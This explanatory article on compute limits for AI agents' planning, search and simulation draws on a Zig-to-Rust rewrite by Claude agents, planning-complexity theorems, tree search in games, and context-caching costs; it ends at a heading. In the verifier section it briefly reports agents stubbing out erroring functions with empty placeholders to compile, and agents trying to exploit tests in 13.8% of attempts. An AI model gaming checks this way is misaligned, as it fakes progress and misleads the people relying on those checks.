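# Compute limits on long-horizon planning and simulation in AI agents

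## What do planning, search and simulation mean for an AI agent, and what do they consume?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting through software tools or a robot's body and reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word. Software called the harness runs the model's commands, returns their output and keeps a record of the work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, but the term usually includes the harness as well.

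The simplest agent only reacts. It has a policy, a rule or network that proposes the next action directly from the current situation. An agent can also plan, which means settling on a sequence of actions before carrying it out. It can search by generating several courses of action and comparing them, and it can simulate by working out what an action would lead to without taking it. Researchers use the term "test-time compute" for the computation a trained model uses during a task, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Reacting uses some test-time compute, since the policy has to run. Planning, search and simulation use more because they require many runs before the agent takes a single action.

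### A program rebuilt in eleven days

Bun is a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Until 2026 it consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents built on Anthropic's model Claude translated those lines into the language Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output, looked for problems and changed their instructions.

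Sumner first spent about three hours planning with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the result down as a guide for the other agents. Memory needed a separate plan because Zig leaves it to the programmer to release memory that a program no longer needs, whereas Rust's compiler (which turns source code into something a machine can run) enforces rules about it. Agents went through the fields of every data structure, proposed how long each field's memory should last, and had two other agents challenge the proposal. Before running the agents on all 1,448 files, Sumner had them translate three.

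Most of what followed was closer to reacting than to planning. After the agents had written the code and sorted out which parts depended on which, the compiler still found about 16,000 errors. Up to 64 agents worked through these errors. One agent read an error and changed the code, two reviewed the change, and a fourth applied their corrections. The line between reacting and planning is blurry here because a language model can write out a lot of reasoning before making even a small repair.

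The reviewers did the simulation. Each saw only the changed code and was told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that closes connections a moment later. The reviewer predicted that Rust would release the block at once, and that the library would keep using it and then release it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewer found the fault without running it. The reviewer, a language model, was acting as a rough world model, which is a learned model that predicts the results of an action. Other world models predict camera images or the motion of a robot's arm.

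An agent can run code instead of predicting what the code will do, but it then needs a verifier, which is a test, program or model that judges whether an attempt succeeded. Bun had an unusually good one. Its test suite was written in TypeScript, a different language from both the old program and the new one, so the same 60,000 or so tests could check both. A weaker verifier caused trouble earlier in the project. When Sumner told the agents to get every part to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. Even the full suite missed some faults, and Sumner counts 19 that were found after the new version had passed. Agents may also try to exploit the verifier. In *SWE-Marathon*, a set of 20 long software tasks, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw agents try to exploit the tests or their environment in 13.8% of attempts.

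A verifier judges a finished attempt. To judge an unfinished one, an agent needs a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given state and can be used in place of looking further ahead. Game-playing programs learn their value functions from millions of games. In the Bun project, the number of failing test files served as a crude value function. It fell from 972 to 23 in two days, from which Sumner could tell that the work was on course. But Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) warn in *ProgramBench* that a single failed test may point to a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed is not a reliable guide to how much of a program works.

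Sumner describes little search in the strict sense of trying many candidates side by side. A clearer case is a similar project at Anthropic, described in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which 16 agents wrote a compiler meant to build Linux, the operating system. When the finished Linux kernel failed to run, the fault could lie in any of its files. The harness built most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the new one. If the kernel worked, the files built with the new compiler were not at fault. If it broke, the agents moved some of those files back to GCC and built again. Each trial is a small rollout, meaning one sequence of actions and outcomes played forward, in a simulation or in the real environment. If one file in a thousand is faulty and every build halves the number of suspects, ten builds will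 find it. Some files failed only in pairs, though, and a thousand files make nearly half a million pairs, so finding those required a cleverer method.

How an agent divides its effort among these activities depends heavily on the model. Yang and colleagues gave agents 200 compiled programs with their documentation, but without the source code, and asked them to write code that behaves the same way. In four models that they examined closely, writing code made up 37.5% to 48.7% of the actions, trying out the original program 22.6% to 34.1%, and reading files 13% to 16%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued a median of 868 commands per task, while GPT 5.4 issued only 17 and wrote nearly all its code in one go. Planning isn't counted separately. It happens in the text that a model writes between commands, so it adds to the number of tokens.

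### Planning horizon and time horizon

The planning horizon and the time horizon are often confused. The planning horizon is how many steps ahead a planner considers before it acts. A chess program that examines positions twelve moves away has a planning horizon of twelve moves. The time horizon is the length of task at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

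METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the second measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and research, and has the model try the same ones. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, that length was about 110 minutes.

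This procedure does not measure how far ahead the model looked or how long it ran. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the figure is not how long an agent can act on its own. In a list of common misreadings, METR (2026) explained that the figure represents the amount of human labor an agent can replace. Agents that succeed are usually much faster than people. The measure is also imprecise. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remain weaker on those that require judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot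 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

An agent can score high on one measure and low on the other. An agent repairing compiler errors one by one may look barely a step ahead, but the Bun agents finished work that Sumner believes would have taken three engineers about a year. (One supervised success does not establish a time horizon of three years, since the measure needs a success rate over many tasks.) A chess program looks far ahead in a game that two people can finish in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues use "horizon" in another sense, for the number of decisions or actions that a task requires from start to finish, regardless of which agent attempts it.

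An agent can complete a long task by repeatedly looking a short way ahead, checking the result and correcting its course. The computation needed to look ahead can grow very rapidly with depth, but it would set a hard limit on what agents can do only if longer tasks always required looking further ahead.

### What the work consumes

Planning, search and simulation all require arithmetic, memory and time. To process one token, a language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses, and large models have many billions of parameters. More reasoning means more tokens, and therefore more arithmetic.

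A model needs memory because it has to use the text that came before. At each step, the harness sends back the record of the work so far, including instructions, files, earlier commands and their output. The system stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole record again. This saves arithmetic, but the chip still has to hold the cached data and move it between its memory and its arithmetic units.

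Sumner reports that before the new version of Bun replaced the old, the agents had written 690 million tokens. They had also read 5.9 billion tokens that the system had to process and another 72 billion from the cache. More than nine tenths of the total was therefore text that the system had already processed at least once, and less than 1% was new writing. This is why a token budget, the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt, usually counts reading as well as writing. The attempts that Desai and colleagues logged averaged 27.2 million tokens each.

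Agents also use ordinary computers, which token counts don't measure. The Bun agents shared a rented machine whose disk was too slow, and one slow text search could freeze the machine for minutes. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Elapsed time differs from the amount of work. A thousand chips running for an hour and one chip running for a thousand hours both use a thousand chip-hours, but the answer takes far longer to arrive in the second case.

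### Work that must happen in order

Whether more machines shorten the wait depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An agent's steps also depend on earlier ones, since it cannot respond to a test result until the test has run. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and a line of reasoning takes 10 million tokens, each building on the last, the reasoning will take about 28 hours, and a second machine will not shorten that time.

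Computer scientists express the general point as Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job must happen in order and n machines share the rest perfectly, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If a tenth of the work must run in sequence, 64 machines finish only about 9 times as fast as one, and adding more machines can never make it 10 times as fast.

Agents on the Bun project could work in parallel, because they could translate one file without waiting for the next. The project's stages still had to follow one another, because a program cannot be tested until it compiles. At the same assumed 100 tokens a second, a single agent would have needed 80 days just to write the project's 690 million tokens. Sixty-four agents writing without a pause would have needed a little more than one day. The project took 11 days, and Sumner's account describes many delays that more agents would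 not have shortened, including slow tests, disk problems, and instructions that needed rewriting after a false start.

Sometimes a task has to be done in sequence only because of how people have set it up. Carlini's 16 agents made good progress while there were many separate failing tests to choose from. When they reached the Linux kernel, which Carlini calls "one giant task", they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so fifteen of them added nothing. Building most of the files with GCC let each agent look for bugs in a different group of files, and the same 16 agents, working no faster than before, made progress again.

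### Three meanings of "limited by compute"

People who call an agent "limited by compute" may mean any of three things, and it is worth asking which.

They may mean that one attempt costs too much. The Bun project would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and Carlini's compiler cost just under $20,000. Whether that is too much depends on the alternative. A bill of $165,000 may look cheap next to a year's pay for three engineers, but it is out of the question for a hobby project. Cheaper chips, smaller models and less repeated reading all reduce the cost.

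They may instead mean that one attempt takes too long. A robot that needs a minute to decide how to catch a falling cup will fail, and a lower price per token won't help. The remedy is to produce tokens faster, run tests faster, or divide the task. Dividing the task does little to reduce the total cost, though. Sixty-four agents may finish sooner than one, but each has to read the shared instructions, so together they can easily use more tokens.

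Or they may mean that too few chips exist for everyone who wants to run agents. An attempt might be affordable and quick but still have to wait for chips. If a thousand companies began a project like Bun's in the same week, they would want 64,000 agents running at once. Only more chips, more electricity to run them or less computation per task can relieve this shortage. Lower prices could make it worse by attracting more users.

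An agent can also fail without reaching any of these limits. Yang and colleagues gave agents up to six hours and 1,000 steps for each attempt to rebuild a program. None of the nine models they tested, all released by spring 2026, fully reproduced any program, yet in 98.1% of the 1,800 attempts the agent submitted its work before running out of time or steps.

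## Why does looking further ahead cost so much?

A planner that considers ten actions at each step has ten outcomes to examine one step ahead. Each of those leads to ten more, so there are 100 outcomes two steps ahead and 1,000 three steps ahead. The number of actions that a planner considers at each step is its branching factor, b. At depth d it has b^d sequences of actions to compare. Computer scientists draw these sequences as a tree, with the present situation at the root and a branch for every action. Counting every level, the tree holds

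1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

positions. When b is 10, about nine tenths of them lie on the last level, and each further step costs nine times as much as all the steps before it put together.

By the same formula, a planner that can examine N positions reaches a depth of roughly log N / log b. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined over 100 million positions a second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). A machine that examines a billion a second would get through 8.64 × 10^13 in a day, enough to search about 14 steps ahead if b is 10. A machine 1,000 times faster would reach about 17 steps in the same time.

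| Branching factor | Depth after one day | Extra depth on a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 6 |
| 10 | 14 | 3 |
| 35 (typical of chess) | 9 | 2 |
| 250 (typical of Go) | 6 | 1 |

Lowering the branching factor helps far more than speeding up the machine. Searching 29 steps ahead with ten actions at each step would require a machine about 10^15 times faster.

Chess programs lower the branching factor, b, by pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees a draw. It turns to another move and sees that one of the opponent's replies wins a queen. It can skip the other replies, because the new move is already worse than a draw. This method, alpha-beta pruning, never picks a worse move than a full search to the same depth would. If the program tries the best moves first, the effective branching factor falls to about the square root of b, which for b = 10 is a little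 over 3. That roughly doubles the depth the program can search with the same amount of computation, but the computation still grows exponentially with depth.

A planner can also save work by recognizing when different sequences lead to the same state. Someone who flips one of 20 light switches at each of 20 steps can do so in about 10^26 ways, but the switches have only about a million arrangements. A planner that stores the arrangements it has already seen needs to examine each one only once. But every extra switch doubles the number of arrangements. A problem with 300 yes-or-no facts has about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

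### What the theorems prove

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gave strong reasons to doubt that any method can avoid this growth in every case. STRIPS is a simple format for planning problems, named after an early robot-planning program. In its propositional form, a problem consists of a finite list of facts, each true or false at the start, along with some goals and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which make certain facts true or false. Nothing happens by chance, and the planner knows everything about the starting state.

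Even so, Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve all its cases in polynomial time. The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

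Planning is hard partly because plans can be very long. In a STRIPS problem with n facts, the shortest plan may have nearly 2^n steps, which is about a billion for 30 facts. STRIPS actions can also represent the steps of any computer with limited memory, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input. A planner that solved every STRIPS problem quickly could therefore quickly answer any question that such a computer can answer.

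Planning becomes easy only under severe restrictions. If actions can make facts true but never false, no plan needs more than n steps, yet the problem is still NP-complete, so it probably has no polynomial method either. Planning takes polynomial time if actions have no preconditions, or if each action has a single effect and never requires a fact to be false. Bylander left open the case where every action has one precondition and one effect. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues were still working on it more than 30 years later in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026).

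Real actions also have uncertain results. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a random next state and earns a reward. If an action could lead to any of a million states, a full tree would need a million branches for that action alone. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) showed that a planner with a simulator can skip most of these branches. Their algorithm simulates each of k actions C times, then repeats this from every resulting state down to depth H. It then works back from the deepest level, averaging over the samples for each action and keeping the best action at each state. With suitable values of C and H, the action chosen at the root is nearly optimal.

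The running time is on the order of (kC)^H. It doesn't depend on the number of states, which could even be infinite, because a small sample can give a good estimate of the average value of the states that may follow, even though it gives a poor picture of which states those are. But the running time still grows exponentially with the planning horizon, H. Drawing fewer samples at deeper levels reduces it to its square root, which is still exponential in H.

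Kearns and colleagues also proved that, in general, no planner that relies only on a simulator can do much better. Consider a tree of depth H with two actions at each step and a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. The earlier steps give no information about where the reward is, so a planner needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls to find it. H must be larger when rewards lose value more slowly with delay. Suppose the reward is worth 1 and the planner must come within 0.01 of the best possible result. If the reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, H is about 44 and the planner needs around 10^13 calls. If it loses 1%, H is about 458 and the planner needs around 10^138 calls.

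Planning takes even more computation when an agent can observe only part of its environment. A robot that cannot see into the next room needs a plan for each thing it might find there, so the search tree branches on observations as well as actions. With ten actions and ten possible observations after each, every step multiplies the tree by 100, and the machine that could search 14 steps ahead in a day can now search only seven. If the planner gets no observations and its plan has to work from every possible starting state, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the hardest cases provably need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

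One way to reduce the computation is to look for a near-best strategy within a restricted class, such as strategies that use only a little memory. Kearns, Mansour and Ng do this in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*. If adjustable numbers define the strategy, a planner can improve them gradually, and the time for each adjustment grows only in proportion to the horizon. The best strategy overall may lie outside the class.

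### What they leave open about ordinary problems

These theorems all concern the hardest problems of a given type and don't show how often an agent meets them. Bylander notes that most planning problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise, but whether everyday tasks fit those assumptions is an empirical question.

The computation needed also depends on whether the plan has to be the best one. A robot can always rearrange stacks of blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up. This plan may include unnecessary moves, but it is good enough for most purposes. Finding the shortest sequence of moves is NP-hard.

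The tree with one hidden reward is especially unlike ordinary work, where an agent can usually see signs of progress. The Bun agents, for example, had failing tests and compiler errors to guide them. Such signals may mislead an agent, but even imperfect ones can work better than blind search.

The theorems also apply to any method of computing, presumably including the human brain. They imply that an agent that plans well across many steps must be exploiting some structure in its tasks, because no practical increase in computing speed would make up for the lack of it. People can't solve PSPACE-complete problems quickly either, yet they plan weddings and build bridges, so the theorems alone don't show that AI agents will plan worse than people.

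### Ways around the exponent

The oldest way to exploit structure is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for where to look first. A route planner, for example, tries roads that lead toward the destination before roads that lead away. Some heuristics come from cases that complexity theory shows to be easy. Planning takes only polynomial time if no action makes a fact false or requires one to be false. Many planning programs therefore solve a simplified version in which nothing ever becomes false, and use the length of that plan to estimate how far away the goal is.

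A value function reduces the depth of the search. A 20-step task with ten actions at each step has 10^20 complete sequences. A planner with a value function can stop five steps ahead, compare the value estimates there, and examine only 100,000 sequences before it acts. Kearns and colleagues suggest using such estimates at the bottom of their tree instead of the zeros in their basic algorithm.

A policy reduces the breadth of the search. If it keeps two of the ten actions at each step, the 20-step tree shrinks to 2^20, or about a million sequences. If a value function also shortens the search to five steps, only 2^5, or 32, remain. But errors in the policy or the value function can lead the planner to choose badly. If the policy leaves out the one good action, a search limited to its suggestions will never find it, however long it runs.

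Hierarchy reduces the search in a different way, by splitting it into smaller searches whose sizes add instead of multiplying. A 30-step task with ten actions at each step has 10^30 possible sequences, which the billion-a-second machine would take about 30 trillion years to search. If the planner knows five subgoals, each six steps from the last, it can search for each separately. That leaves 5 × 10^6 sequences in total, which take five milliseconds. Even if the planner had to choose each subgoal from ten candidates and work through all 100,000 combinations from scratch, it would need only about eight minutes. The Bun agents benefited from a similar division when they translated the program file by file.

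But achieving one subgoal can undo or block another. In a classic example, which Bylander also uses, block C sits on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that puts A on B first must take it off again to move B, while putting B on C first buries A under both. The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. A planner that completes one subgoal before considering the other will miss it.

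Hierarchical planning saves the most computation when the planner can fill in the details of any outline it chooses. If outlines often turn out to be impossible, the planner has to go back and try others, which uses up much of the saving. Good subgoals therefore encode knowledge about the task, as a good policy or value function does.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is the best-known way to combine a policy with a value function. It grows the tree a little at a time and uses most of its computation on promising branches, rather than examining every sequence to the same depth. In the version that game programs use, one neural network supplies both the policy and the value function.

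The search tree starts with only the current position, and the program repeats a cycle, called a simulation, hundreds or thousands of times. In the selection phase, the program moves down the tree from the current position, choosing a move at each position, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. It then expands the tree by adding that position. The network evaluates the new position, giving a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. In the backup phase, the program returns along its path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new estimate in that move's average. When the budget runs out, the program usually plays the most visited move from the current position.

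Early versions of Monte Carlo tree search estimated a position's value by playing random moves from there to the end of the game, hence the name "Monte Carlo". A value network makes those long rollouts unnecessary.

How the search divides its effort depends on the selection rule. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses a common form, in which the program chooses the move a with the highest score:

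score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far for move a, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P(a) is the probability that the network gives the move before any search. N is the number of visits to the position, and N(a) is the number of times the program has tried the move from there. The constant c, which Braun sets at 1.5, controls how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly but the program has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the program tries them more often.

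Suppose that move A wins a pawn and the network gives it a probability of 0.6, while a quiet move B gets 0.3. After 100 visits to the position, the program has tried A 80 times, with an average value of 0.30, and B 19 times, with an average of 0.15. A's score is 0.30 + 0.11 = 0.41, and B's is 0.15 + 0.23 = 0.38, so the next simulation goes to A. The search then finds a dangerous reply to A, and the next three simulations each return −0.7. A's average drops to 0.26 and its score to 0.373, while B's score rises slightly to 0.378, so the next simulation goes to B. The program never rules A out, and will return to it if B's score falls below A's.

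With unlimited simulations, this kind of search converges on the best move, but it can take a very long time if that move looks bad at first, because the program will rarely visit it. The method therefore doesn't contradict the theorems. It does well when the network's first guesses are good enough to steer the search.

Search is also partly sequential, since each simulation uses the results of earlier ones. A program can run several at once, but it must then choose each path without the results of the others. Braun ran 16 at a time for the largest searches, which gave a faster answer but made the choices somewhat less efficient.

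### What search added in Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself. During training it ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. That isn't enough to examine every sequence of even two moves, because Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and so about 62,500 two-move sequences.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much search added to a trained network's playing strength. They used Elo ratings, in which a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. When the network played its most probable move without searching, it rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015 (3,144). With five seconds of search per move on a machine with four of Google's AI chips, it reached 5,185, far above the version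 that beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles (3,739). Even without search during play, the network owed much of its strength to search, because it had learned from 29 million games in which search chose the moves.

A more recent chess experiment shows how the gains from search change as a program searches more. Braun trained a small network, with 6.32 million parameters, for two and a half days on eight GPUs. The finished program then used different amounts of search in games against Stockfish 13, an established chess engine.

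| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The search grows tenfold at each of the last three rows, and each time the rating gain is smaller than the one before. The ratings have margins of error of about 50 points either way, so the difference between the last two gains may be noise, but the overall slowdown is clear. Some of the slowdown may come from chess itself, because frequent draws leave a stronger player less room to show its strength. At the largest budget, 56 of the 100 games against the tougher opponent were draws.

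Neural networks can play chess well without any search. A network with 270 million parameters, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess. The leading engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings as 3,652 and 3,444, though on a different scale from the Lichess rating.

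AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go built in, so it could compute the exact result of any move. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, had to learn to predict what its actions would lead to. Its model turns the current situation into a set of numbers and updates them for each imagined action. From these numbers it predicts the reward, the best next action and the eventual outcome, rather than the whole board or screen. Monte Carlo tree search then runs on these predictions.

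*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) compared MuZero's learned model with a perfect simulator in Go. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet it kept up with the perfect simulator when both searched for up to ten seconds. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) later reported that raising the time per move from 0.1 to 50 seconds added more than 1,000 points. This 500-fold increase in search time works out to roughly 110 points per doubling.

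Longer searches helped MuZero much less in 57 Atari games than in Go. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, levelled off, and then fell a little with much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate in Atari. If so, the extra simulations were exploring futures that wouldn't happen, a danger that also arises when agents plan with learned models of video or physics. MuZero did well in Atari even with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy.

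### Exchanging training for search

Compute can be used to improve the network or to search longer with the existing one. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one can substitute for the other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones chose Hex because the rules are simple and the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saving copies at many points during training. These copies then played on the 9×9 board with search trees of between 1 and 512 positions.

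For a given playing strength, ten times as much training computation cut the search needed by a factor of about 15. This held until the search tree had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected a gain in strength to take much less computation during play than in training. The explanation Jones proposes for why the two trade so evenly is that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might arise.

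Whether more training or more search uses less compute overall depends on how much the program will play, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Suppose the original training takes T units of compute and search over the program's lifetime takes S. With ten times the training and a fifteenth of the search, the total changes from T + S to 10T + S/15, which is lower only if S is more than about 9.6 times T. Heavy training therefore makes sense for a program that millions of people will use, and long searches make sense when there are only a few important decisions to make.

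The Hex results also show how much a learned network can slow exponential growth. The computation needed to train a program to perfect play still grew exponentially with the width of the board, but only about sevenfold for each added row and column, or roughly 120,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9. Over the same range, the number of ways to arrange black tokens, white tokens and empty cells on the board grows by a factor of about 10^34.

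Among programs still short of perfect play, one with twice the training computation of its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Jones points out that the same would happen if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computation and the highest number won. These figures may not apply elsewhere. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar relation between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but that does not establish that training and search trade off at the same rate.

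### Why games suit search

A game program has an exact simulator that takes very little compute to run. AlphaGo Zero could carry out about 4,000 simulations a second, including the network's evaluations, and take back any move it had tried. An agent that edits a program may have to run a test suite to check an edit. If the suite takes a minute, 1,600 trials for one decision take about 27 hours. Some actions can't be tried out first, since an agent can't unsend an email to see how the recipient would have responded to a different one.

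Games also have few legal moves per turn. Even Go has only about 250, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^50 different ten-token commands at a computer's command line. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the planner needs a policy to rule them out. Tree search over text is possible only because the model proposes a handful of continuations, and the search cannot consider any others.

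The rules of a game also determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn a value function from the results. No such rule determines whether a report is persuasive or a piece of software is easy to maintain. Even among games, MuZero's search doesn't directly handle those with hidden information, such as poker, and its model allows only one result for each action in a given situation.

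Some tasks outside games share part of this structure. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can accept or reject a step in moments, and a failed attempt does no damage. But there are so many possible steps that a prover depends heavily on a policy that suggests good ones. By contrast, an agent negotiating a contract cannot replay the conversation, doesn't know what the other side wants, and may not learn for years whether the deal was good.

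## How do language-model agents spend computation on long tasks?

Most language-model agents do little search. They make one attempt at a task and use most of their computation to write out reasoning and reread their own records. An agent with a larger budget can put it all into one longer attempt (serial spending) or divide it among several independent attempts (parallel spending). Tree search and teams of agents combine the two.

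### Reasoning before an action

A model that must name its next action immediately can use very little computation to choose it. If it writes out its reasoning first, each token adds another pass through the network, and later tokens can build on earlier ones. Longer reasoning therefore takes more computation and more time.

Even brief reasoning before acting can help an agent a lot. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, completed 14.8% of web-browsing tasks when it named each action immediately and 23.8% when it reasoned first.

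Reasoning works only with information already in the agent's record or training. An agent booking a hotel can think about one listing for an hour without learning that the next page has a better one.

### Acting, observing and rereading

An agent has to act to learn something new. It usually follows a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", in which the model writes a thought before each action and reads the result before writing the next thought. *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025) points out that this loop runs in one direction, so an agent can neglect an alternative it passed over early on.

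Because the model rereads its record on every turn, reading dominates on long tasks. Take an agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its record on every turn, counting its reasoning, its commands and their output. After 200 turns the record holds 200,000 tokens. But the model has read nothing from it on the first turn, 1,000 tokens on the second and 199,000 on the last, which comes to

1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 1,000 × (200 × 199)/2 ≈ 20 million tokens.

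That is about 100 tokens read for every token added. If each turn adds m tokens, an agent reads mT(T − 1)/2 tokens over T turns, so a run twice as long requires about four times as much reading. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth in working agent systems. Shortening tool output so that each turn adds half as many tokens halves the reading, but halving the number of turns cuts it to about a quarter.

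Caching removes most of the repeated processing. In the example, the system processes each of the 200,000 tokens once, then reuses the results from the KV cache when later calls repeat those tokens. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that requests from GitHub Copilot's coding agent had a median context of 68,000 tokens, a median of 63,000 tokens already in the cache, and a median reply of 247 tokens. By those medians, about 93% of the input was cached, nearly the same share as in the Bun project.

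Cached text still adds work, because the chip has to fetch the stored results for every new token. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* applies its energy formula to the Copilot figures and calculates that using the KV cache takes 13.3 times as much energy as it does for an ordinary chat request, whether or not the system saves the cache between requests.

Prices reflect this, with new input costing five to six times as much as cached input for the models in *CliffCompaction* (2026). At a fifth of the price, the example's 20 million cached tokens cost as much as 4 million new ones. Caching therefore cuts the cost of input almost fivefold, but rereading accounts for about 95% of what remains, and the total still grows with the square of the number of turns.

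The saving also depends on leaving the start of the record unchanged. If the harness edits an early passage, the system has to process everything after it again. Trimming can also create extra work for the agent. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and reread it.

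### Compaction and sparse attention

Every model has a context limit, the most text it can read at once, and a long enough run will reach it. Most coding agents respond with compaction, which shortens the record of the run. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), when the record passes a set length, OpenAI's Codex has the model summarize all of it and continues from the summary. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) finds variations in other agents. OpenCode deletes old tool output before resorting to a summary, and Cline lets the model request a summary when the record becomes unwieldy.

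If the agent in the example compacted its record to 5,000 tokens after every 50 turns, it would read about 6 million tokens instead of 20 million. The record would never exceed 55,000 tokens, so the total read would grow in proportion to the number of turns rather than the square of that number. Each compaction makes most of the cache useless, but the new record is short and the system has to process it only once.

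A summary can leave out information the agent later needs. The model writes it before anyone knows what the rest of the task will require, which is why *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) calls a summary a prediction about the session's future needs. *KVMem* (2026) shows formally that two different histories can have the same summary, which is then not enough to make a later decision that depends on how they differ. For example, a user might say on the third turn that the agent must never touch a certain file. If the summary omits this, the agent has no sign that the rule existed. Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

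Keeping a shorter record of its work can improve an agent's performance. *Lost in the Maze* describes a web-research agent that periodically summarizes its work and chooses which search results to open. With OpenAI's o3, it answered 56% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. That was 8 points more than any other open-source framework in the comparison, and it made four to six times fewer tool calls. Choosing which results to open may also have contributed to these gains, so they may not be due to the summaries alone.

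Sparse attention reduces computation without removing anything from the record. Ordinarily, a model compares each new token with every earlier one. With sparse attention, it first uses a less demanding calculation to pick out the earlier tokens that seem relevant, then makes the full comparison only with those. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that this cut attention computation in the model of the same name by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts and halved the GPU cost of handling 128,000 tokens.

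A passage that the model skips on one turn under sparse attention is still available on the next, unlike a passage lost in compaction. But the model can still miss something it needs. An early version of GLM-5 with sparse attention matched or beat the ordinary version on three of four tests with 128,000 tokens of text. On the fourth, HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different passages, it scored 63.0, compared with 66.3 for the ordinary version. Overlooking passages would probably lower the score on such a test, but a three-point difference on one test is weak evidence that this happened.

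### Thinking longer or acting more

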